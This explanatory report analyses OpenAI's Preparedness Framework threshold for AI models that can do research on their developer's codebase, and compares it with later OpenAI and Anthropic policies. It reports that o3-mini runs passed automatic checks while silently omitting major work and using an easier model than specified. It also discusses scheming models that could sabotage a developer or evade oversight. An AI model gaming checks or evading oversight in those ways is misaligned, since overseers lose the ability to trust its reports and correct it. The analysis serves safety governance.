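# AI that can do open-ended research on its developer's own code: the High autonomy threshold and rules for internal use

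## The 2023 threshold and the rules attached to it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, defines a High threshold for model autonomy and sets rules for what the company would do if one of its models reached it. A model reaches the threshold when it can carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on the code OpenAI uses to build its models, and when those tasks are a significant step towards the model improving itself. OpenAI committed not to release a High model until safeguards had reduced the risk, but its staff could still use the model inside the company, including on the code for the next one.

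### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer makes one by running a training program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and then solves tasks well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The processing power used for training and experiments is called compute, and it is the developer's largest expense. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a 2025 essay by an engineer who had just left the company, describes nearly every other cost there as a rounding error by comparison.

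To train and release a model, developers also need a lot of other code that prepares data, spreads the work over many chips, tests the result and serves it to customers. The large shared body of such code is the developer's production codebase. The former engineer described OpenAI's as one giant repository, written mostly in Python, that contained both libraries by Google veterans and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. The team doing the work usually made the design decisions, so the engineer came across half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. Some tests took about half an hour even when they ran in parallel. A newcomer, human or machine, has to learn to navigate all this before changing anything, so working on a production codebase is a harder test than working on a small practice one.

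Engineers rarely edit such code directly. They make their changes on a separate copy, a branch, and then open a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. Colleagues read the proposal, look for bugs, ask for corrections and approve it, and the exchange stays on record. Machines now do part of this reading too. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that Codex, its coding agent, reviewed every internal pull request. (An agent is a model that has tools and carries out a task over many steps.)

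A pull request is one part of an AI researcher's work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to try. They design experiments, which means writing and debugging code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and watch for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest ideas for the next cycle. Most ideas at OpenAI began as small experiments, according to the former engineer, and went into a bigger training run only if the results looked promising. The bigger the run, the more the job resembled keeping a huge distributed computer system working.

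The stages of research take very unequal amounts of time. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen spoke to eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning were vital but quick, while coding and debugging took most of the time, even for senior people. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single component. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the spread of coding agents, so the split of hours has probably shifted since. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is modelled on a US database that breaks occupations into tasks. It lists over sixty tasks in six categories, some as specific as watching a training run and fixing it when something goes wrong. Epoch AI also points out that a tidy coding exercise is very different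 from coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. The research group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for new precautions, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The companies write these policies themselves and can revise them.

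### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's version came from its Preparedness team, announced in October 2023. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a US Senate forum on 6 December that the company wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk beyond hypothetical scenarios and towards measurement. OpenAI published the framework twelve days later. It defined catastrophic risk as anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

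OpenAI chose four categories to track: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It would rate a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, once before safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and once after ("post-mitigation"). To avoid underrating a model, testers would also examine versions trained to bring out the dangerous ability. They would repeat the tests whenever effective compute (roughly, compute adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. A high enough rating in any one category would trigger the rules. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and said it expected to refine them.

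OpenAI included autonomy on the list for two reasons. A model that acts on its own lets people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts and resists attempts to shut it down. A model also needs autonomy to copy itself out of the company, gather resources or improve itself. In 2023, OpenAI grouped AI research with self-replication under autonomy, so the scale mixes skills as different as renting a server and redesigning a training run.

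| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction | The step is clear and the outcome easy to understand |
| Medium | Reliably chain varied actions and acquire resources, such as a cloud server or a paid freelance job; or, with basic supporting software, complete well-specified coding tasks in a toy or standalone repository | The model understands programming well and copes moderately with real-world errors |
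| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase that form a significant step on the critical path to self-improvement | AI research speeds up at once, though continual improvement remains unproven |
| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably in the wild with minimal instruction; or copy itself out past prevailing security; or do AI research fully autonomously | People would find the model very hard to control, and autonomous research could start an intelligence explosion |

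To reach the High level, a model must be able to "execute open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase", where ML stands for machine learning. The definition also uses "critical path", a project management term for the chain of steps that determines how long a whole project takes, so only time saved on those steps makes the project finish sooner. OpenAI's one example is a pull request at the company in which the model uses internal tools and documentation to train a new model on highly diverse datasets, so that the new model edits codebases better.

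To do that, a model would have to work out what data might help, learn tools that exist only inside the company, write code that fits the existing training system, get a training run to work and submit the result to colleagues for merging. The skill the new model gains in this example, editing codebases, is the same one the old model needed for the job.

Medium is far below High because somebody has already specified the task, and the repository is small or built for the purpose. Critical is above High because the model does the research itself instead of contributing a step to a research programme that people run. OpenAI's example is a model that finds and validates, without help, a twofold improvement in compute efficiency, which means getting the same result from half the processing power.

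OpenAI mentioned an intelligence explosion only at the Critical level, and defined it in a footnote as "a cycle in which the AI system improves itself", with each improvement making the system capable of more, until the process runs away. In the same footnote, OpenAI worried that a concentrated burst of gains could come faster than the company could anticipate or react to.

### Why the line sits where it does

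OpenAI considered High serious because a model that can solve open-ended tasks offers "an immediate speedup for AI research". Solving them would also show that the model can keep track of a large amount of context and adapt to it. OpenAI ranked High below Critical partly because solving such tasks does not show that a model can orchestrate a series of improvements, so the gains might be bounded and "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". It also did so because models at this level would still depend on access to compute and other resources.

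Both considerations are weaker for a model working inside the company than for one loose on the internet. The first is about missing evidence, and a model that passes every test for High could be capable of more than those tests measure. The second is about compute. A runaway model would have to steal or buy it, but a developer that wants its model's experiments to succeed will supply it. Zvi Mowshowitz, an early reader, wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that he thought the High autonomy threshold was too high and that the step from there to Critical might be short.

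The definition also set no test score at which a model would count as High, so the rating depended heavily on the judgement of whoever read the results. OpenAI did publish a sample scorecard, which it labelled as illustrative. One item under autonomy was long-term research engineering, such as finding ways to save compute in the main phase of training or tracking down bugs that had made a model worse. The sample success rate for that item was zero.

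OpenAI made one such judgement in its January 2025 safety report on o3-mini. Better coding and research engineering had made o3-mini the first OpenAI model to reach Medium on autonomy. It still did poorly on tests of real-world machine-learning research relevant to self-improvement, and OpenAI treated good performance on them as a requirement for High. The 2023 rules governed OpenAI's releases for about sixteen months, until it launched o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its first release under a rewritten framework.

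### The three safety baselines

What a rating meant in practice depended on three commitments, which OpenAI called safety baselines. They applied to all four categories alike.

OpenAI called the earliest of these rules asset protection. If a model reached High before safeguards were applied, or was forecast to, OpenAI would harden its security by then. The aim was to prevent exfiltration, the copying of the weights out of the company, because a thief could run the model without any of OpenAI's safeguards. Hardening "might require" limiting access to a short list of named people, with strict approval for anyone else, running the model only in restricted environments, or giving information security a higher priority.

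OpenAI would deploy only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards. A model that scored High before safeguards could still be deployed if they lowered its score to Medium, and OpenAI suggested that restricting access to trusted parties might be enough. In the sample scorecard's autonomy example, a model could buy server space and do freelance jobs before safeguards were applied, but failed at both afterwards.

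The limit on development was one level looser. OpenAI would continue developing only models that scored High or below after safeguards. If it expected a model to reach Critical, it promised to have enough safeguards ready to hold the model at High, and to keep making the model more capable only if it was reasonably sure this was safe. Work to make the model safer could continue regardless. OpenAI also required dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

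That last demand was the only one of its kind, and it did not apply at High. A High model could in principle be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the baselines would not require any evidence about this before engineers gave it access to the production codebase. The April 2025 rewrite addressed misalignment during internal use, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this with approval.

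### What counted as deployment

In a footnote to the introduction, OpenAI defined deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact" and development as activities that enhance the technology. Giving a model to the company's own engineers does not release it, so the Medium ceiling on deployment did not apply to internal use. The ceiling on development did not prevent internal use either, because it limited further work on the model itself, and even that work could continue at High.

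This permission follows from the document's definitions, though no sentence grants it outright. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached the same reading with regret and noted that Anthropic, a rival developer, had counted internal use as deployment in its own policy that year.

The rule on asset protection did apply inside the company. A short list of named users limits internal use, and in writing there of "deploying only into restricted environments," OpenAI seems to have used "deploying" more broadly than its own footnote allowed. But these were measures that security might require, and they were meant to keep the model from getting out. OpenAI could adopt all of them and still let the listed users have a High model work on the training code.

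### Who decided

The Preparedness team ran the tests, kept the scorecard and sent a monthly report to a new Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The advisory group, drawn from across the company, weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, made the decision and could act without waiting for the group's advice. Leadership also appointed the group's members and chair, in consultation with the board. The board could reverse leadership's decisions. This power drew attention because the previous board had briefly ousted the chief executive, Sam Altman, only weeks before. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases* led with it.

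Outside checks were more limited. OpenAI promised audits by qualified independent parties, either at intervals set by the advisory group or when leadership or the board asked for them. It also planned safety drills at least once a year and a fast track for risks that developed suddenly.

OpenAI illustrated the procedure with a hypothetical model that turns out to be High in persuasion. The team's monthly report proposes the new rating, and the chair of the advisory group accepts it. This triggers two baselines, so the company holds back the release until safeguards bring the model down to Medium and tightens security against theft. Leadership approves the plan, the board does not overturn it, an outside auditor confirms the result, and the model goes on sale.

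The 2023 framework gives no matching example for autonomy, but the same steps would apply. The leadership and the board would learn that the company had a model able to do significant work on its own successor. They would have to approve a security plan and hold back the release. The procedure would not require them to decide whether the company's researchers should meanwhile use the model on the production codebase, although an "immediate speedup" of research was OpenAI's own reason for rating such a model High. A ban on release does not address risks that arise from that work. The framework thus left open whether it is safe to use such a model on the code that builds its successor.

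## Which tasks meet the definition

To reach High on autonomy, a model must be able to do tasks that are open-ended and novel, take place on a production codebase, and form a significant step on the critical path to self-improvement. A single task must meet all four conditions, so neither excellent research in a practice repository nor routine maintenance of the company's production code counts. OpenAI gives one example, a pull request that trains a new model to edit codebases better. Any reading of the conditions that excludes this example must be too strict.

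### The four conditions

In a well-specified task, someone has already decided what counts as finished, and a program can often check it. In an open-ended task, the worker decides what counts as finished, what to try and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) class most existing experiments as well-specified, including an automated search for faster ways to train a small language model, in which agents beat the human baseline. They count only a few projects as open-ended, in which an AI system wrote a whole research paper for people to judge. They argue that an agent cannot rely on maximizing a score to choose its hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question.

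OpenAI's example is less demanding than writing a paper from nothing. The pull request has a stated aim, better codebase editing, so a person may set the goal. The model has to work out how to reach it, including choosing the data, the experiments and probably the measure of success. A model that could beat the best human result on any given measure would still not meet the definition if a person always had to supply the measure and the dataset.

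The reading of "novel" that best fits the example is that nobody has a worked solution for the model to copy. The word could also mean new to the field, the company or the model, but the first is too strict, because training a model on more varied data is a familiar kind of project, and the last is too lenient, because almost any new bug report would qualify. Some tests follow the same idea. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two papers that were not yet public. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers from 2025, kept the data and the older methods, and removed the new method each paper had introduced. A model that can rebuild any published technique from its description but can't make progress without one does not meet the novelty requirement.

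Changes to a production codebase must also meet standards that the task doesn't state. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. Roughly half of those that passed the automated tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human changes that the projects had merged). Some broke other code, some did not fix the problem, and some were just badly written. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, so METR did not conclude that the models lacked the ability to write acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

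Real projects also contain old drafts and failed attempts, so a model that does good research only in a clean folder does not meet this condition. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks built from researchers' own unfinished projects, with those leftovers still in the folders. When graded only on the requested result and general good practice, three of the seven models succeeded on about 69% of tasks. When the grading also covered whether the agent had respected earlier decisions and the state of the files, the same work passed on only 28% to 40% of tasks. The best model met every requirement on 66%. In one task, the agent had to repair a broken training program. Two attempts got it running again, but one of them changed how the program handled coordinates and measured errors, so it no longer followed the method in the reference paper.

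The last condition, a "significant step on the critical path", concerns both how much the work contributes and whether it contributes to the next model. Automating the company's billing might save a lot of money without bringing the next model any closer. A practical test is whether the next model would arrive noticeably later or be noticeably weaker without the work. The answer depends on what is limiting the company's progress at the time. While researchers spend most of their hours debugging, as Owen's interviewees did in 2024, a model that debugs training runs is on the critical path. If agents take over the debugging and researchers then spend their days waiting for chips, the same skill would contribute much less to the next model.

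OpenAI worded this condition loosely in other ways too. It wrote that the task "would constitute" a significant step, so a good result can still show the ability even if colleagues never merge it. It also used "self-improvement" loosely, since the model in the example trains a different model without changing its own weights.

### Seven cases

The verdicts below apply the four conditions to constructed cases. Some depend on details that a one-line description leaves out.

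| Case | Open-ended | Novel | Production codebase | Critical path | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a Kaggle-style contest | Partly | Partly | No | No | Below High |
| Writing a fast kernel to a given specification | No | Possibly | Yes, if merged | Possibly | Below High |
| Running a hyperparameter sweep on the real training code | No | No | Yes | Possibly | Below High |
| OpenAI's pull-request example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High |
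| Carrying out a research idea that a person chose | Yes, if the design is left open | Usually | Yes, if done there | Depends on the idea | High if all four hold |
| A team of agents whose work a person reviews | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | High if the task qualifies |
| Finding and validating a twofold compute saving alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if validated there | Yes | Critical |

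Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 of them into a test for agents, which OpenAI used in its autonomy ratings. The organisers of each contest supply a clear problem, clean data and a fixed score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that working these out is often part of the job in real AI research. They still believed that a model able to solve a large share of the contests could probably do many open-ended tasks too. That now looks doubtful, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. Winning a contest is evidence of some skills that High requires, but it does not meet the definition.

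A kernel is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a chip. If a specification fixes the inputs, the outputs and the speed to beat, writing the kernel is not an open-ended task, even though a much faster kernel could bring the next model forward by more than many open-ended projects would. This is because OpenAI drew the line by the kind of ability a task requires, not by the size of its effects. Medium covers well-specified coding in a toy or standalone repository, and High covers open-ended work on production code, so well-specified work on production code fits neither description. A model that can do such work but not open-ended work stays at Medium by default.

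A hyperparameter sweep does not meet the definition. Hyperparameters are settings, such as how fast a model learns, that researchers choose before training starts. In a sweep, they try many values and keep the best. Doing this on the real training code takes some care with the company's tools, but the method is old and the steps are known. The task would meet the definition if the model had noticed an odd result in the sweep, worked out a cause and redesigned the training method to fix it.

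OpenAI stipulates that its pull request example is High, but a test built from pull requests can lack the features that make the example High. For OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, testers restored an internal repository to its state before an employee's change, gave the model a description of the change and ran hidden tests on the result. People wrote the descriptions, the tests and the hints. A model that passes has worked on production code, but someone else decided what to change, so even a perfect score would not show that the model could do the original job. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a closer parallel from 2026, in which a model handled the later stages of another model's training from a fairly underspecified prompt.

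A model that gets its research question from a person can still qualify as High if it designs the experiments, runs them and interprets the results, since the goal is also given in OpenAI's own example. If the person also supplies a full experimental plan, the project becomes a well-specified task. Most real instructions will fall somewhere between a question and a plan, so a developer that wants to apply the definition needs to keep the instructions as well as the results.

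What a team of agents achieves can count as one model's ability if all the agents are copies of that model. OpenAI promised to rate models using the best known techniques for eliciting their abilities, and running many copies under supporting software is one of those techniques. A team that combines models from different companies is harder to classify, because the framework rates models one at a time. Human review does not disqualify the work, since pull requests are reviewed anyway. If the reviewer only accepts or rejects a finished result, it is still the agents' own work, but a reviewer who redirects them every few hours is supplying part of the judgement that the definition requires of the model.

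**The twofold saving** is OpenAI's own example of Critical, provided that the model works alone. The model has to "identify and validate" the saving, which means deciding where to look for it and then showing that it holds outside a small experiment. If a person chose the component and the scoring measure and let the model try ten thousand variants, the result could be just as valuable to the company but would show much less about the model's abilities. Smaller savings that a model finds for itself in the main training code would be a reasonable sign of High.

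### Four things that are easy to confuse with High

Everyday coding help can greatly speed up research even if no model is High. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that most people he meets at frontier labs now write code entirely through AI systems and increasingly use them to write the tests too. These people may still choose the projects and break them into tasks. OpenAI expected research to speed up as a result of High ability, but a company could get a similar speedup by giving models many small, well-specified jobs. A measured gain in productivity is therefore not enough to rate a model High.

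Surviving and replicating outside the company takes different skills from doing research. OpenAI tested o3-mini on tasks such as creating a Bitcoin wallet and setting up a server to run another model, and it tested research ability separately with contests and pull requests. A model could be an excellent research engineer and still fail to keep itself running on rented servers, and a program can copy itself without any research ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates the two, partly because they need different tests.

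High does not require fully autonomous research, though the human share of the work can become small before it disappears. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that people made a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its work with Claude, but that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. A low percentage does not by itself show that the people are dispensable, because a few decisions can determine the direction of a whole research programme.

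Access is the easiest of these to change. A model without a password to the repository cannot submit a pull request, but the company can give it one in minutes without making it any more capable. The 2025 framework treats restricted permissions as a safeguard, separately from the claim that a model lacks the ability to act autonomously. The 2023 framework was less clear because its ratings after safeguards combined the two. A High model whose safeguards stop it from doing research tasks could be rated Medium, just like a model that never had the ability. For decisions about internal use, the rating before safeguards is more informative because the company's own researchers are the most likely to get a version with fewer restrictions.

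### What the definition leaves open

Zvi called the framework "very vague" in several places and thought that it relied on the company honouring its spirit. The autonomy threshold partly supports that complaint. OpenAI required a model to complete chains of actions "robustly" at Medium, but at High it wrote only that the model "can execute" the tasks, so on a literal reading a single success would be enough. A looser requirement would be odd at a higher level, and OpenAI may not have intended the difference.

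For a similar reason, it is unclear how much human help the definition allows. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity requires a model to work "without human intervention", and its Critical level for research requires full autonomy. The High level for autonomy states neither requirement, which suggests that some help is allowed. A sensible limit would be the help a manager gives a capable employee: a goal, access to the tools, and comments on finished work. If a person has to split the project into small pieces, or tell the model which of its results to believe, the person is doing the open-ended part.

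OpenAI did not name a judge of novelty either, and the candidates all have weaknesses:

- **Conference reviewers** disagree too much. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.
- **AI graders** are cheap, but Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that superficial novelty can fool them.
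- **Experts who have worked on the same question** can judge in detail, though they may prefer their own approach. The ones whom Kirgis and colleagues recruited gave the two AI papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality and rejected both.

Those last scores suggest that novelty is a fairly easy condition to meet and is not very informative by itself. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) notes that it remains unclear whether ideas judged novel lead to better performance. A developer can check more directly by training the new model and measuring whether it improved. It would then only need to determine, from records rather than by subjective judgment, whether the agent had a solution to copy.

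### One success and reliable success

In *ResearchGym*, an agent based on GPT-5 was given older methods and beat them in only 1 of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the method from the published paper, which a major conference had highlighted. Whether this result shows that the model can do the task depends on the purpose of the assessment.

For a company that wants to save time, the time it takes to check an agent's work matters as much as the success rate. Suppose a person needs *w* hours to do a task, reviewing one attempt by an agent takes *r* hours, and an attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The company will need 1/*p* attempts on average, which will take *r*/*p* hours to review. Leaving compute costs aside, handing over the task saves time only if *p* is greater than *r*/*w*. At 1 success in 15, a 40-hour task is worth handing over if each review takes less than about 2 hours and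 40 minutes. A timer can check a kernel with almost no human effort, so rare successes there are valuable. Open-ended research takes much longer to check, and Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time for each review.

This calculation also assumes that reviewers catch the failures. On a few of the agentic tasks in its o3-mini tests, OpenAI found that every run that passed the automatic check had silently left out major parts of the work. In several, o3-mini had used an easier model than the one the task specified. OpenAI did not count these runs as successes, but it had to inspect them by hand to find the omissions.

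Repeated attempts help less than an average success rate suggests. In *MLE-bench*, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If every attempt at every contest had had the same independent 16.9% chance, eight attempts would have produced a medal in about 77% of contests. The actual figure was lower because some contests were easy for the model and others were out of reach however often it tried. A developer therefore cannot assume from an average success rate that more computing will bring success on any given task.

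For safety, one real success matters more. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or tools may bring out more. An unaided success shows that the model has the ability in some form, and further training may make it dependable. The 2023 rules could account for this without settling what "can" means, because OpenAI had to harden security as soon as it forecast that a model would reach High. One success on a task like the pull-request example would be a good reason for such a forecast.

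The more reliably a model succeeds, the less work people have to do. If a model gets each of ten steps in a project right 90% of the time, and an error at any step ruins the result, it will complete the project about 35% of the time. A researcher who catches mistakes between steps can make this model very useful, and it may well deserve a High rating. Without the researcher, it would fail at most of its projects, and a long series of improvements, each building on the last, would soon fail too.

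## How later frameworks define the same danger

OpenAI replaced the 2023 definition on 15 April 2025, in version 2 of its framework. The High threshold now describes how much a model helps the company's researchers, rather than a task the model can do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also set thresholds for AI research, and both companies' thresholds now depend partly on how fast AI progress becomes. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, and the companies attach very different duties to crossing their thresholds.

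### How OpenAI divided model autonomy

OpenAI split the old autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, became a "tracked" category alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI tests for tracked capabilities and ties duties to them. Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and autonomous replication became "research" categories, which OpenAI studies but has not yet tied to firm duties.

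OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It judged that a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities met these criteria. It thought its accounts of how the other two abilities would cause harm were not mature enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected that autonomy was emerging too fast to wait for mature accounts, and that a company cannot protect itself by preparing only for dangers it can describe in detail.

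OpenAI now rates a model High if its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024. The threshold depends on the total help the model gives, so the model need not be able to do an engineer's whole job. It could fail at half the tasks and still qualify by being very fast at the rest. As Zvi noted, meeting this threshold takes much less ability than replacing the assistant would. He found it odd that OpenAI did not name a percentage, and guessed that a strong assistant for everyone would speed up the work by 50% to 100%.

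Some models would get a different rating under the new definition. A model that could complete the task in OpenAI's old pull-request example, but only rarely and at great expense, might have been rated High in 2023 but would not be now. A coding assistant that can work continuously but needs a person to specify every job could be rated High now, although it would not have met the 2023 definition.

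The fixed baseline counts cumulative gains. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, research could speed up severalfold in steps that were each too small to count. The choice of year also matters. Zvi argued that existing models would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025 if OpenAI had measured from 2021, and he asked why the baseline should be 2024. OpenAI did not explain the choice in the framework.

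OpenAI gives two definitions of Critical, and meeting either one is enough. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is a superhuman research agent. The second, the lagging indicator, is generational improvement at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. At that pace, a generational step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks.

If each generation takes four weeks, a company that waits several months to be sure will have trained about three generations. Zvi expected at least four, because each new model would help to build the next, and he considered a warning at that point far too late. He added that he had been told the lagging indicator was only a secondary backstop. That addresses the complaint about timing, but the main definition is still the superhuman agent, and Zvi thought that threshold was far too high as well. An unaided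 twofold compute saving, which was enough for Critical in 2023, falls well short of outperforming the best human researchers.

Zach Stein-Perlman was less worried about the lower threshold, High. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that the High threshold for self-improvement was "not too high" and that models below it were not scary in this category. His judgement is compatible with Zvi's, because High determines when precautions start and Critical determines when development has to stop. Both objected more strongly to what OpenAI would do once a model was High.

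### What a High rating requires

OpenAI's table of duties lists only security controls for a model that is High in self-improvement. These include strict limits on access, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring, outside audits, and approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure. Most of these make the weights harder to steal. A few could also restrain a model working inside the company, since an agent's changes to critical infrastructure would need the same approval.

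For High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires the same security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before release and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's reason for the misalignment safeguards is that a model that can hack and act for a long time without direction might get around the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to track every other risk.

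That reason applies at least as well to a model that works on the production codebase. Such a model may not need to break into anything, because the company has already let it edit the code that trains and tests models. Zvi thought something was wrong with a framework that let a model be High in self-improvement without having to meet the misalignment requirements. He also pointed out that, according to the table, OpenAI could give the public access to such a model once its security was good enough. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that internal use of a model at this level would trigger the misalignment safeguards.

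Other passages suggest that OpenAI might have to do more than the table requires. Under a general rule, any covered system that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before OpenAI deploys it. OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes significant agents that it deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. This is a broader use of "deployment" than in 2023. Read literally, the two passages mean that OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before its staff start using a High research agent.

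It is hard to tell what those safeguards would have to achieve. For the other two categories, OpenAI names a harm that a High model could cause, such as more frequent terrorist attacks with known biological agents. For self-improvement, it says only that reaching High may mean acceleration is beginning, and that by then the company should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. The Safety Advisory Group could reasonably conclude that security controls meet the general rule.

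Long-range autonomy is another possible trigger. OpenAI lists, as a "potential response" to that ability, a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category. A High research model that can work for days without direction would seem to need such a report. But OpenAI set no threshold for long-range autonomy and did not say when it would test for it. Stein-Perlman called the result confusing and suspected that even the duty for cybersecurity might depend on this ability. Another section's heading refers to increasing safeguards before internal use, but its text covers only models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it.

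Even if the misalignment safeguards do apply, they are loosely specified. OpenAI can show that it has dealt with each plausible route to severe harm by establishing one or more of five claims:

- the model cannot act autonomously
- it has good values
- it reliably follows instructions
- human and AI oversight would catch it
- it lacks the access it would need to cause harm

An agent that runs its own experiments in the production codebase could hardly satisfy the first or the last claim. The claims about values and instructions rest largely on how the model behaves in tests and in earlier use. Stein-Perlman objected that this evidence is weak if the model is scheming, because it could do something catastrophic so rarely that testers never see it. He thought the claims about oversight and access could be good, but OpenAI did not say how much assurance would be enough for any of the claims.

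### The halt at Critical and the announced rewrite

If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified any in April 2025, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI can end the halt by writing a standard and meeting it, and no outside body has to agree that the standard is good enough.

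OpenAI first had to apply this rule in the summer of 2026, when it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and kept on hold its largest planned training run and a significant share of the work on Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and described stronger safeguards for releasing the model. It is not clear that slowing development for a while and then adding release safeguards would work for self-improvement, where the danger comes from development itself.

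On 18 August 2026 OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI planned to involve outside organisations in the rewrite. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team in July. By early December, news coverage had not reported a finished rewrite and *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, so version 2 appears to remain in force.

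OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, and treats self-improvement as one source of "loss of control". The middle of its three tiers describes a model that is broadly equivalent to an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can also reliably evade detection. OpenAI does not say how it would classify a model that is excellent at research but bad at deception. The document covers internal use in only "some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

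### Anthropic's changing line

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. According to Anthropic (2026), a model met the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling, meaning growth in effective compute. Like OpenAI's 2023 definition, the lower threshold described work that a model can do, but it used a whole job as the standard instead of a single kind of task.

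Anthropic's duties at the lower threshold were quite unlike OpenAI's. Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. In May 2025, a month after OpenAI published version 2, Anthropic said in a policy change that the dangers at this level generally came from AI systems that might sabotage the company from within, and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. If Anthropic was right, the one duty in OpenAI's table for High self-improvement addresses the smaller part of the problem.

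The entry-level threshold became difficult to apply as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks after the February conclusion.

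Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), apparently the latest, has a single threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research.

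Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together have the effect of nine times the compute. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an effect of 9 × 9 = 81 times the compute. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the work may produce less than twice the progress.

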